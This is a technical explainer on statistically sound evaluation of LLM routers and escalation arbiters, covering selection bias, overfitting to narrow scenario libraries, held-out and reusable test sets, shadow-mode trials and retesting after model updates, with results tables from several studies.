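Each level is at least as high as the one before, provided the tested routers include the option of always using any one model. The third level is usually unknown. A disappointing router might have had poor information or used good information badly, and we can't tell which from its score.

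The third level is easier to estimate when the router's information is simple. If a router is given only the type of task, its best strategy is to use the best model for each type. Lee's table estimates this level, but the estimate is probably too optimistic because Lee chose and scored the models on the same questions.

### Choosing the best model on the test data

The first level has a similar problem, because researchers often choose the best single model from the test results. Suppose eight models are each right 65% of the time and make independent errors. On 200 questions, the best of the eight will score about 70% on average. An ordinary 95% interval around that 70% is calculated as if the model had been chosen before the test, so it doesn't account for the luck of coming first.

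This luck raises the baseline when researchers measure an oracle gap, so the gap tends to look too small. An ordinary confidence interval for the gap can also be too narrow, because another sample could easily change which baseline is chosen.

Shihab and colleagues correct for this by allowing for every model that could have been the best. They calculate a confidence interval for the oracle and a wider one for each of the eight models, so that all nine contain their true values at least 95% of the time. The smallest plausible gap is the oracle's lower limit minus the highest of the models' upper limits. For school science questions, these limits are about 93.9% and 92.3%, which makes the smallest plausible gap about 1.6 percentage points.

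They used the same approach for a set of 11 policies: always using each of the eight models, and three trained routers. All figures below are in percentage points:

| Questions | Measured oracle gap | Ordinary interval | Corrected interval | Gain of the best policy, corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 9.7 | 6.6–13.6 | 1.6–18.1 | 0–12.2 |
| Everyday situations | 28.0 | 23.0–33.4 | 16.2–39.3 | 0–18.8 |
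| School mathematics | 20.0 | 14.7–26.2 | 4.1–35.6 | 0–20.9 |
| General knowledge | 30.7 | 25.5–36.2 | 18.1–42.6 | 0–17.5 |

The corrected intervals are much wider, but all four lower limits for the oracle gap are above zero, so other models correctly answered some questions that the best single model missed. Each model answered each question only once, so these intervals don't separate reproducible strengths from lucky answers.

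The last column doesn't show that any router beats the best single model, but routers may still be useful, since the intervals include gains of 12 to 21 points. The lower limits can't fall below zero because the 11 policies include always using the best model.

The best router's measured gains were 1.4 to 2.6 points. That is a net gain of four questions in science and three in mathematics, which can't be statistically significant under McNemar's test, since even a 4 to 0 split has a *p*-value of 0.125. Shihab and colleagues write that strong routers beat the best fixed model. In these two subjects, that is true of the questions tested but may not hold for new ones.

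Small technical choices can have an effect of the same size. Rounding the models' confidence scores to four decimal places turned about a third of them into exactly 1, which created ties. This lowered the accuracy of picking the most confident answer from 87.3% to 86.0% on science questions and from 67.0% to 64.0% on everyday situations.

### Fixing the baseline in advance

Engineers can avoid most of this correction by choosing the baseline on separate scenarios. Shihab and colleagues compared the two approaches in a pilot with four models and 100 to 150 questions per subject. With the corrected intervals, only one of three subjects had an oracle gap clearly above zero. When they chose the baseline on half the questions and measured the gap on the other half, the gap was clearly above zero in all three subjects. The result held for 20 other random splits.

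The second approach measures the gap between the arbiter and the model that the engineers chose, which may not be the best one. A company deciding whether to replace its current specialist with an arbiter usually needs this comparison.

The same precaution applies to arbiters, because engineers often try many prompts and settings and report the best. If they test 20 arbiters that are no better than the baseline, and the results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significantly better at the 5% level. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026), a comparison of models for drone decisions, acknowledges that its statistical tests don't correct for choosing among many candidates.

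Wang's video study tested a method that predicts how well a new video generator will perform from its results on at most 50 prompts. On one set of 405 prompts, the method recovered 25% of the gain available from adding the generator, compared with 21% for a simpler method. When Wang repeated the comparison with five different splits of the data, the simpler method recovered 4% and the new one did worse than leaving the generator out. Wang rejected the new method and warns that a four-point lead on one set of prompts is not evidence of an improvement.

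## What goes wrong when an arbiter is tuned on a narrow set of scenarios?

An arbiter can beat its best specialist by a statistically significant margin on a library of scenarios and still do worse than that specialist in real use. A significance test accounts for luck in the choice of cases, but it assumes that new cases will be like the old ones. If the library is narrow, tuning fits the arbiter to features that new cases don't share, which is called *overfitting*.

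### A threshold that depends on one case

Suppose an arbiter escalates any case where its confidence is below a threshold, and engineers choose the lowest threshold that escalates all ten must-escalate cases in a library. If its confidence is below 0.80 in nine of them but 0.96 in the tenth, that one case raises the threshold from 0.80 to just above 0.96. Suppose also that the workplace handles 10,000 cases a day, 2% of which need a human. If 40% of the ordinary cases fall between those two thresholds, the higher one adds about 3,900 reviews a day, and these achieve nothing if someone mislabelled the tenth case.

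The threshold can also be too low. If new must-escalate cases are like the ten in the library, each has a one in eleven chance of getting a higher confidence than all ten, because any of the eleven is equally likely to have the highest. An arbiter that missed none in the library would therefore miss about 9% of new ones on average, or 1.6% if the library had 60 such cases. Conformal risk control, described earlier, allows for this automatically, but neither it nor the calculation above holds if the new cases come from a different kind of machine or customer.

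*MaskClaw* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall in escalation that may have this cause. The system runs on a user's own device and decides whether an AI agent may send a screenshot to an outside service. It can allow this, mask the private parts or ask the user, which is a form of escalation. The last column below shows escalation recall, the share of cases labelled "ask" in which the system asked.

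| Version and cases | Cases | Right decisions | Recall on "ask" cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, pilot | 120 | 75.8% | 70.0% |
| Preliminary, held-out | 732 | 61.6% | 47.8% |
| Preliminary, full set | 832 | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Final, full set | 832 | 71.7% | 37.7% |

The preliminary figures are inconsistent. The pilot and held-out cases add up to the full set of 852, so recall on the full set should lie between recall on the two parts, but it is lower than both. Zhao and colleagues don't explain this or say that they tuned the system on the pilot.

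The fall in recall could also be chance. Only 80 of the 832 cases are labelled "ask", so a pilot of 120 would contain about 12. If the system asked in seven out of ten such cases, its true recall could be from 35% to 93%. The 14-point fall in right decisions is harder to explain by chance, but the pilot cases may have been easier.

The last two rows are more informative because they cover the same 832 cases. The final version made many more correct decisions overall, but it escalated to a human in slightly fewer of the cases where it should have. When fewer than a tenth of cases need a human, engineers can raise overall accuracy a lot without improving escalation.

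### Learning which specialist wins, but not why

A selector can also pick the right specialist by relying on a pattern that holds only in the library. Suppose nearly all the noisy recordings come from one motor, and the classifier does badly on that motor because of a loose sensor. A trained selector will learn to avoid the classifier on noisy recordings, which fails in a factory where the noise has another cause.

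Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, traced a failure like this in routers. Many routers use an *embedding*, which turns a question into a list of numbers so that questions with similar meanings are close together. A nearest-neighbour router finds the 100 closest training questions and picks the model that did best on them. Torti and colleagues studied the benchmarks RouterBench, which combines seven datasets, and SPROUT, which combines six.

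When every dataset appeared in the training data, about 96% of a question's neighbours on RouterBench came from the same dataset as the question, as did about 97% on SPROUT. The router was in effect identifying the dataset, which helps explain why routers do little better than a fixed table on familiar data.

The researchers then left out one dataset at a time and tested the routers on it. Most of a question's neighbours came from a single other dataset with a similar topic or format, which was rarely the one that best predicted which model to use. The table shows the average value of the chosen answers (correctness minus a penalty for price) across 13 penalty sizes.

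| Method, tested on left-out datasets | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.662 | 0.758 |
| Neighbours with similar meaning | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| Neighbours with similar meaning and the same answer format | 0.697 | 0.758 |
| Neighbours by an LLM's internal state | 0.701 | 0.773 |

On familiar RouterBench datasets, the ordinary nearest-neighbour router had scored 0.728 and the best single model 0.699. On unfamiliar ones, that lead disappeared.

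The last row replaces the embedding with the internal state of an LLM partway through processing the question. This works better, and on RouterBench most of the improvement seems to come from finding neighbours with the same answer format (multiple-choice or free text). Format matters much less on SPROUT, so something else must also be helping there. Torti and colleagues chose which layer of the LLM to use after exploring RouterBench data, so the gain on SPROUT is cleaner evidence, though they report that other layers gave similar results.

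These gains depend on including price in the score. When the score measured only correctness, no router beat the best single model on left-out datasets. Several scored exactly the same as that model on RouterBench, 79.2%, so they had probably learned to choose it every time. A router's ability to find a cheaper model doesn't help an arbiter that has already paid for every specialist's answer.

### A weakness that familiar data hid

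Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *VL-RouterBench*, ran a similar test on routers that choose among 17 models to answer questions about images. They trained the routers on 11 datasets and left out three others, which contain university-level questions, competition mathematics and charts.

| Method | Accuracy on familiar datasets | Accuracy on left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RouterDC | 73.6% | 68.8% |
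| VLC | 72.1% | 69.4% |
| MLP | 71.6% | 55.5% |
| Oracle | 94.9% | 96.8% |

MLP is a small network that works from fixed embeddings of the text and image, while RouterDC and VLC also retrain the part that produces the embeddings. MLP was two points behind RouterDC on familiar datasets but 13 points behind on the left-out ones. An engineer who saw only the first result might reasonably have picked MLP for its speed. For almost every left-out question, at least one model had the right answer, so the routers didn't fail for lack of right answers.

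All three routers traded some accuracy for a lower price. Judging by the results for each dataset, always using the strongest single model would have scored about 79% on the left-out questions, at more than five times the price of the two better routers.

### Good choices among bad proposals

A narrow test can also hide a gap in the candidates an arbiter chooses between. In 2023, a planner called PDM won a competition on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recordings of real driving. It generated 15 paths by combining five speeds with three small sideways offsets, simulated each one, scored the results and followed the best one. This is arbitration among proposals, and it worked well because most of nuPlan is ordinary driving.

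*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten et al., 2024) introduced interPlan, a set of rarer driving situations such as roadworks and crashed vehicles. None of the existing planners tested, whether hand-written or learned, could handle these situations safely. PDM's paths all followed one lane, so if something blocked that lane, better scoring could not produce a path around it. The best result came from a new planner in which an LLM chose the manoeuvre and a rule-based program carried it out. These results are too old to show how well today's driving systems cope, but the failure is relevant to any arbiter that can only choose among proposals. Engineers could have found this problem by checking how often at least one proposal was acceptable in the rarer cases before tuning the scoring further.

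### Dependence on wording and recording style

A policy may also rely on how someone phrased a request or made a recording. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (Huot, Kaisers and Lapata, 2026) tested whether routers make the same choice when a question's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. The changes were typos, synonyms, rearranged sentences, full paraphrases and irrelevant additions.

Nearest-neighbour routers were most accurate when they chose among purpose-built specialists, but rewording also changed their choices most in that setting. Typos changed their choices about as much as full paraphrases did. An LLM that chose according to written instructions was stable under every kind of change.

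This study measured whether the choice changed, and a different choice isn't necessarily a worse one. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router that scored only 22.62 for stability on a public benchmark, *RouterArena* (2025). Its developers attribute this to narrow margins, since a small change in the embedding can reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores. If the two models are about equally good, the reversal does little harm. The benchmark is also harsh, because it used an LLM to rewrite 420 questions with instructions to make the changes "intense, obvious, and aggressive".

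Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Without Embeddings*, tested a router that uses 128 text patterns, such as punctuation, capital letters and mathematical notation, instead of an embedding. Across four benchmarks it averaged 76.43%, compared with 76.41% for the best router with an embedding and 73.50% for the best single model. Its accuracy fell only to 75.62% after typos, substituted words, restructured sentences and paraphrases, a smaller drop than one would expect from a router that relies on such patterns.

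Lu and colleagues reused the stored scores, so that figure depends on each model answering the reworded question as well as the original. Still, it suggests that much of the instability in routers' choices does little harm. The patterns probably reflect the type of question, and a mathematics question with typos still looks like mathematics.

Unstable escalation is more worrying than unstable selection. A customer still gets a good answer when an arbiter switches between two equally good specialists, but if it escalates one wording of a complaint and not another, a typo may determine whether a person ever sees the case. Engineers can test for this by adding reworded copies of scenarios and counting changes in selection and escalation separately.

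Images and sensor recordings need equivalent tests. *ReLope* (2026) describes a method that predicts from a model's internal state whether its answer about an image is right. Noise, blur and file compression lowered the method's AUROC by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 5.3 for a simpler method. The test kept the correctness labels from the clean images, so it measures how steady the predictions are but doesn't show whether the model's own answers got worse.

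### Tuning repeatedly against one test set

Engineers can overfit to test cases they never look at. Suppose a test has 200 cases, and the only decision is whether to escalate. An engineer writes 101 rules that decide every case by coin toss, and sees only each rule's overall score. The engineer then reverses every rule that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 101. The vote will be right about 71% of the time on those 200 cases, but 50% of the time on new ones. Real tuning starts from better ideas than coin tosses, but keeping whatever raises the score leaks information about the test cases into the arbiter in the same way.

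*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes an arbiter that its developers improved step by step. It belongs to a support system for users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The system reviews a chatbot's answers and diagnoses the cause of any failure, such as a missing document or a failed search. A tree of 28 rules makes one diagnosis, an LLM judge makes another, and a gate policy decides which to use. The table shows how often five policies agreed with human experts.

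| Gate policy | 99 training records | 45 evaluation records |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the rule tree | 73% | 64% |
| Always use the judge | 80% | 71% |
| Use the judge if its confidence is at least 0.8 | 77% | 67% |
| Use the judge if the tree relied on a weak rule | 81% | 71% |
| The same, and the judge's confidence is at least 0.7 | 82% | 71% |

The three best policies scored 9 to 11 points lower on the evaluation records. The rule tree on its own also fell by 9 points, so the drop was probably due to harder records rather than overfitting. The last policy's lead over the tree shrank only from nine points to seven, a change of about one evaluation record (2.2 points).

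All three scored 71%, so the evaluation records also can't show which is best. Jiang and colleagues deployed the policy in the fourth row because engineers can inspect its conditions and predict what it will do, which is a sensible way to choose when the scores are tied.

The researchers tested 16 versions of the system in all, four of them as controls, and accepted three changes. Agreement with the experts rose from 74% to 85% on a revised set of 98 training records and from 67% to 77% on 52 evaluation records. The improvement was nearly as large on the evaluation records as on the training records, but a net gain of five evaluation records is too small to rule out chance.

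Their procedure probably deserves part of the credit. Before each test, they named the records that a change should fix and the ones it should leave alone, and they kept the evaluation records out of design decisions. They lapsed at least once, when they undid a change to the judge's instructions after agreement on the evaluation records fell from 72% to 66%. This used the evaluation records to choose between two versions. One such choice does little damage, but dozens would in effect turn the evaluation records into training records.

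*MaskClaw* shows that instructions tuned to a fixed score can still fail when followed step by step. Zhao and colleagues had a program rewrite the system's instructions for up to 20 rounds, keeping each version that improved the score. They then applied a second check, which followed the instructions step by step. For cleaning up stored photos, 66% of 189 candidate instructions met the standard on the fixed score, but only 13% also passed the second check. For money transfers, the figures were 52% and 12%. Many candidates included the right privacy rule but asked for confirmation at the wrong moment or left out a step.

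Repeated testing isn't always the main problem, though. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers had used for years to compare models. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that years of reuse had done little harm. However, the old test set had 50,000 images, and a set of 45 records gives far less protection against the effects of reuse.

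### A specialist that has changed

Stored outputs go out of date when someone updates a specialist. Suppose specialists A and B disagree on 100 recordings of a certain type, and B is right on 60 of them and A on 40. The arbiter learns to follow B on this type. A new version of A then corrects 30 of its 60 errors:

| | Old version of A | New version of A |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 40 | 70 |
| B right | 60 | 60 |
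| Arbiter right, following B | 60 | 60 |

A is now the better specialist for these recordings, but the system gains nothing from the upgrade because the arbiter still follows B. Replaying the stored outputs won't reveal the problem, since the library still contains answers from the old version of A, which are worse than B's.

An update can also invalidate the escalation threshold. If a new version reports 0.95 where the old one reported 0.85 for answers of the same quality, the arbiter will stop escalating cases it should pass to a human. Replacing an LLM that serves as the arbiter can also shift the threshold, as described earlier.

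Even without an update, stored outputs can differ from what the live system would produce. *AskALCF* uses an LLM to expand each question into several searches. Two runs with identical settings produced different searches for all 78 questions tested, which changed the final diagnosis in 16% of cases. Jiang and colleagues now store one set of searches so that everyone gets the same result. This makes comparisons fair, but the live system still generates new searches, so a score from one stored set may be somewhat too high or too low.

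### Leaving out whole families of scenarios

The most direct test of whether a scenario library is too narrow is to leave out a whole family of scenarios, such as one factory, one type of fault or one customer group. Engineers tune the arbiter on the other families, test it on the missing one, and repeat for each family. This goes further than keeping each machine's recordings in one split, because it removes every machine of a certain kind from the tuning data.

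The worst result matters as much as the average. *ReLope* left out each of five datasets in turn, and its method came first on four. On the fifth, a collection of visual mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.67, well below the 0.83 of a method that needs no training. The average would badly mislead an organisation planning to work on problems like those in the fifth dataset.

A library with five or six families gives only a rough idea of how the arbiter would do on a new family. The families may also have more in common with each other than with future cases, for example if they all come from the same company. And leaving out a family can't test how the arbiter handles a situation nobody thought to include.

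The LLM fine-tuned on escalation decisions, described earlier, could apply its arithmetic to a new subject only when it was given an accuracy figure. A library can't supply that figure for a subject it doesn't cover.

### Sealed and reusable test sets

To avoid tuning against the test, engineers can seal a set of scenarios and use it only for the final decision. Someone outside the development team should hold the set and run the test. It should contain enough must-escalate cases to distinguish between the policies being compared. If the engineers open it and find that 45 records can't separate three policies, they have used up the set and learned little. If the result leads to changes, they need a new sealed set to judge the next version.

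A *reusable holdout* is a way to get more tests out of one hidden set. Dwork and colleagues described the best-known method in *The reusable holdout* (2015). It works like this:

1. Engineers submit a new version of the arbiter, and a program scores it on both the tuning set and the hidden set.
2. If the two scores are close, the program returns only the tuning score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden cases.
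3. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, the program returns the hidden score with a little random noise. This warns the engineers that they have overfitted, and uses up part of a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the hidden set needs replacing.

The program also adds noise to the comparison, so engineers can't work out individual labels from small changes in the result. In the coin-toss example, the vote would score 71% on the tuning set and about 50% on the hidden set, and the program would report the difference.

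The noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of any single case, so the method works better with large test sets. The noise hardly matters with 10,000 cases, but with 60 must-escalate cases it would probably obscure the differences engineers want to measure. A reusable holdout also protects only against overfitting to the hidden cases. If these come from the same narrow source as the tuning cases, both scores will be too high and the program won't detect the problem.

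### Live trials without authority to act

In a live trial of this kind, often called *shadow mode*, the arbiter records its decisions on real cases while people or an existing system continue to handle them. The arbiter can do no harm, and the trial includes cases that nobody chose for a scenario library.

Engineers can detect some problems without labels. If they estimate from the library that the arbiter will escalate 10% of real cases and it escalates 20% of the first 1,000, the difference is far too large to be chance. Either the real cases differ from those in the library or a specialist has changed. Engineers can also check whether the specialists' rate of disagreement, their confidence and the rate of missing inputs differ between the library and real cases.

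Unlabelled cases can't show whether the decisions are right. Jiang and colleagues ran their diagnostic system on 2,174 real exchanges with the chatbot. After tuning, the share in which it couldn't identify a cause fell from 41.4% to 14.2%. But experts had labelled only 150 of the exchanges, and had chosen them to include enough of each type, so Jiang and colleagues warn against applying the accuracy on those 150 to the rest.

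Labelling a modest number of cases makes a live trial much more useful. If the arbiter and the current process disagree on 400 of 5,000 cases, experts can label those 400 and a random sample of the rest. The labels on the 400 show which is better, and the sample can be used to estimate how often the two agree but are both wrong.

Like replay, a trial in which the arbiter has no authority to act can't show the consequences of its decisions, including whether reviewers would keep up with the escalations. To learn that, an organisation eventually has to let the arbiter act on some low-risk cases.

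### Adding scenarios from incidents

After a mistake in real use, engineers can add the case to the library so that later versions have to get it right. This steadily widens a narrow library, but the fix for one mistake can cause new ones. Zhao and colleagues turned users' corrections into new instructions for five situations, including money transfers and app permissions. On 47 tests designed for those situations, the average share of right decisions rose from 24% to 100%. But in an exploratory test on the wider benchmark, targeted instructions fixed five cases, broke two that should have stayed the same and harmed five outside the intended situation.

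A fix can also seem to work when it has done nothing. Because hosted models vary between runs, engineers should rerun the old version as well as the new one. Jiang and colleagues did this when they changed a prompt to stop their chatbot from asking customers unnecessary questions. They tested it on 288 questions with two LLMs:

| | First run, old prompt | Second run, old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
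| Claude Opus 4.8 asked a question | 145 | 128 | 101 |
| GPT-5.6 asked a question | 69 | 68 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 failed to ask when it should have | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 failed to ask when it should have | 15 | 17 | 24 |

Opus asked 44 fewer questions with the new prompt, but it also asked 17 fewer when the researchers reran the old one. The other 27 are better evidence that the new prompt works. The last two rows show that the new prompt also made both models fail more often to ask for information they needed. A library built only from complaints about unnecessary questions would not have contained the cases that reveal this.

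Incident cases should go into the tuning set or a separate set of regression tests, not the sealed test. By definition, the current arbiter got them wrong, so a different arbiter that is no better overall will get some of them right and look like an improvement. Incidents also come only from mistakes that somebody noticed. If all the specialists agree on a wrong answer and nobody complains, the case never reaches the library, which is another reason to check a random sample of ordinary cases.

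### Retesting after a change

After rerunning a changed specialist on the whole library, including the sealed scenarios, engineers should replay the existing arbiter on the new answers. In the example with specialists A and B, this would show that A had overtaken B. The arbiter may need retraining, and engineers should choose the escalation threshold again even if accuracy has hardly changed.

"Change" should include anything that can alter a specialist's answers, such as its prompt, its length limit or the documents it searches. Jiang and colleagues edited a prompt without changing its meaning and tested the edit twice. It altered 9 of 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in the other, but only two of the changes were the same in both. Most of the changes were therefore random variation between runs, and a real effect has to be larger than this variation to be noticeable.

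To measure this variation, engineers need to run the old version twice. They have to do this before the switch, because a provider may withdraw the old model. Providers can also update a hosted model without announcing it. Running a small fixed set of scenarios every day would give an early warning. If many more answers change than usual, engineers should rerun the whole library.

Full retesting can take a lot of time when specialists are slow or change often. A quicker first step is to run the new version on a random sample plus all the must-escalate cases. If its answers and stated confidence barely differ from the old ones, the full run can wait a few days. But a sample can easily miss a change that affects only one rare type of case, so it should include every case of the high-stakes types.
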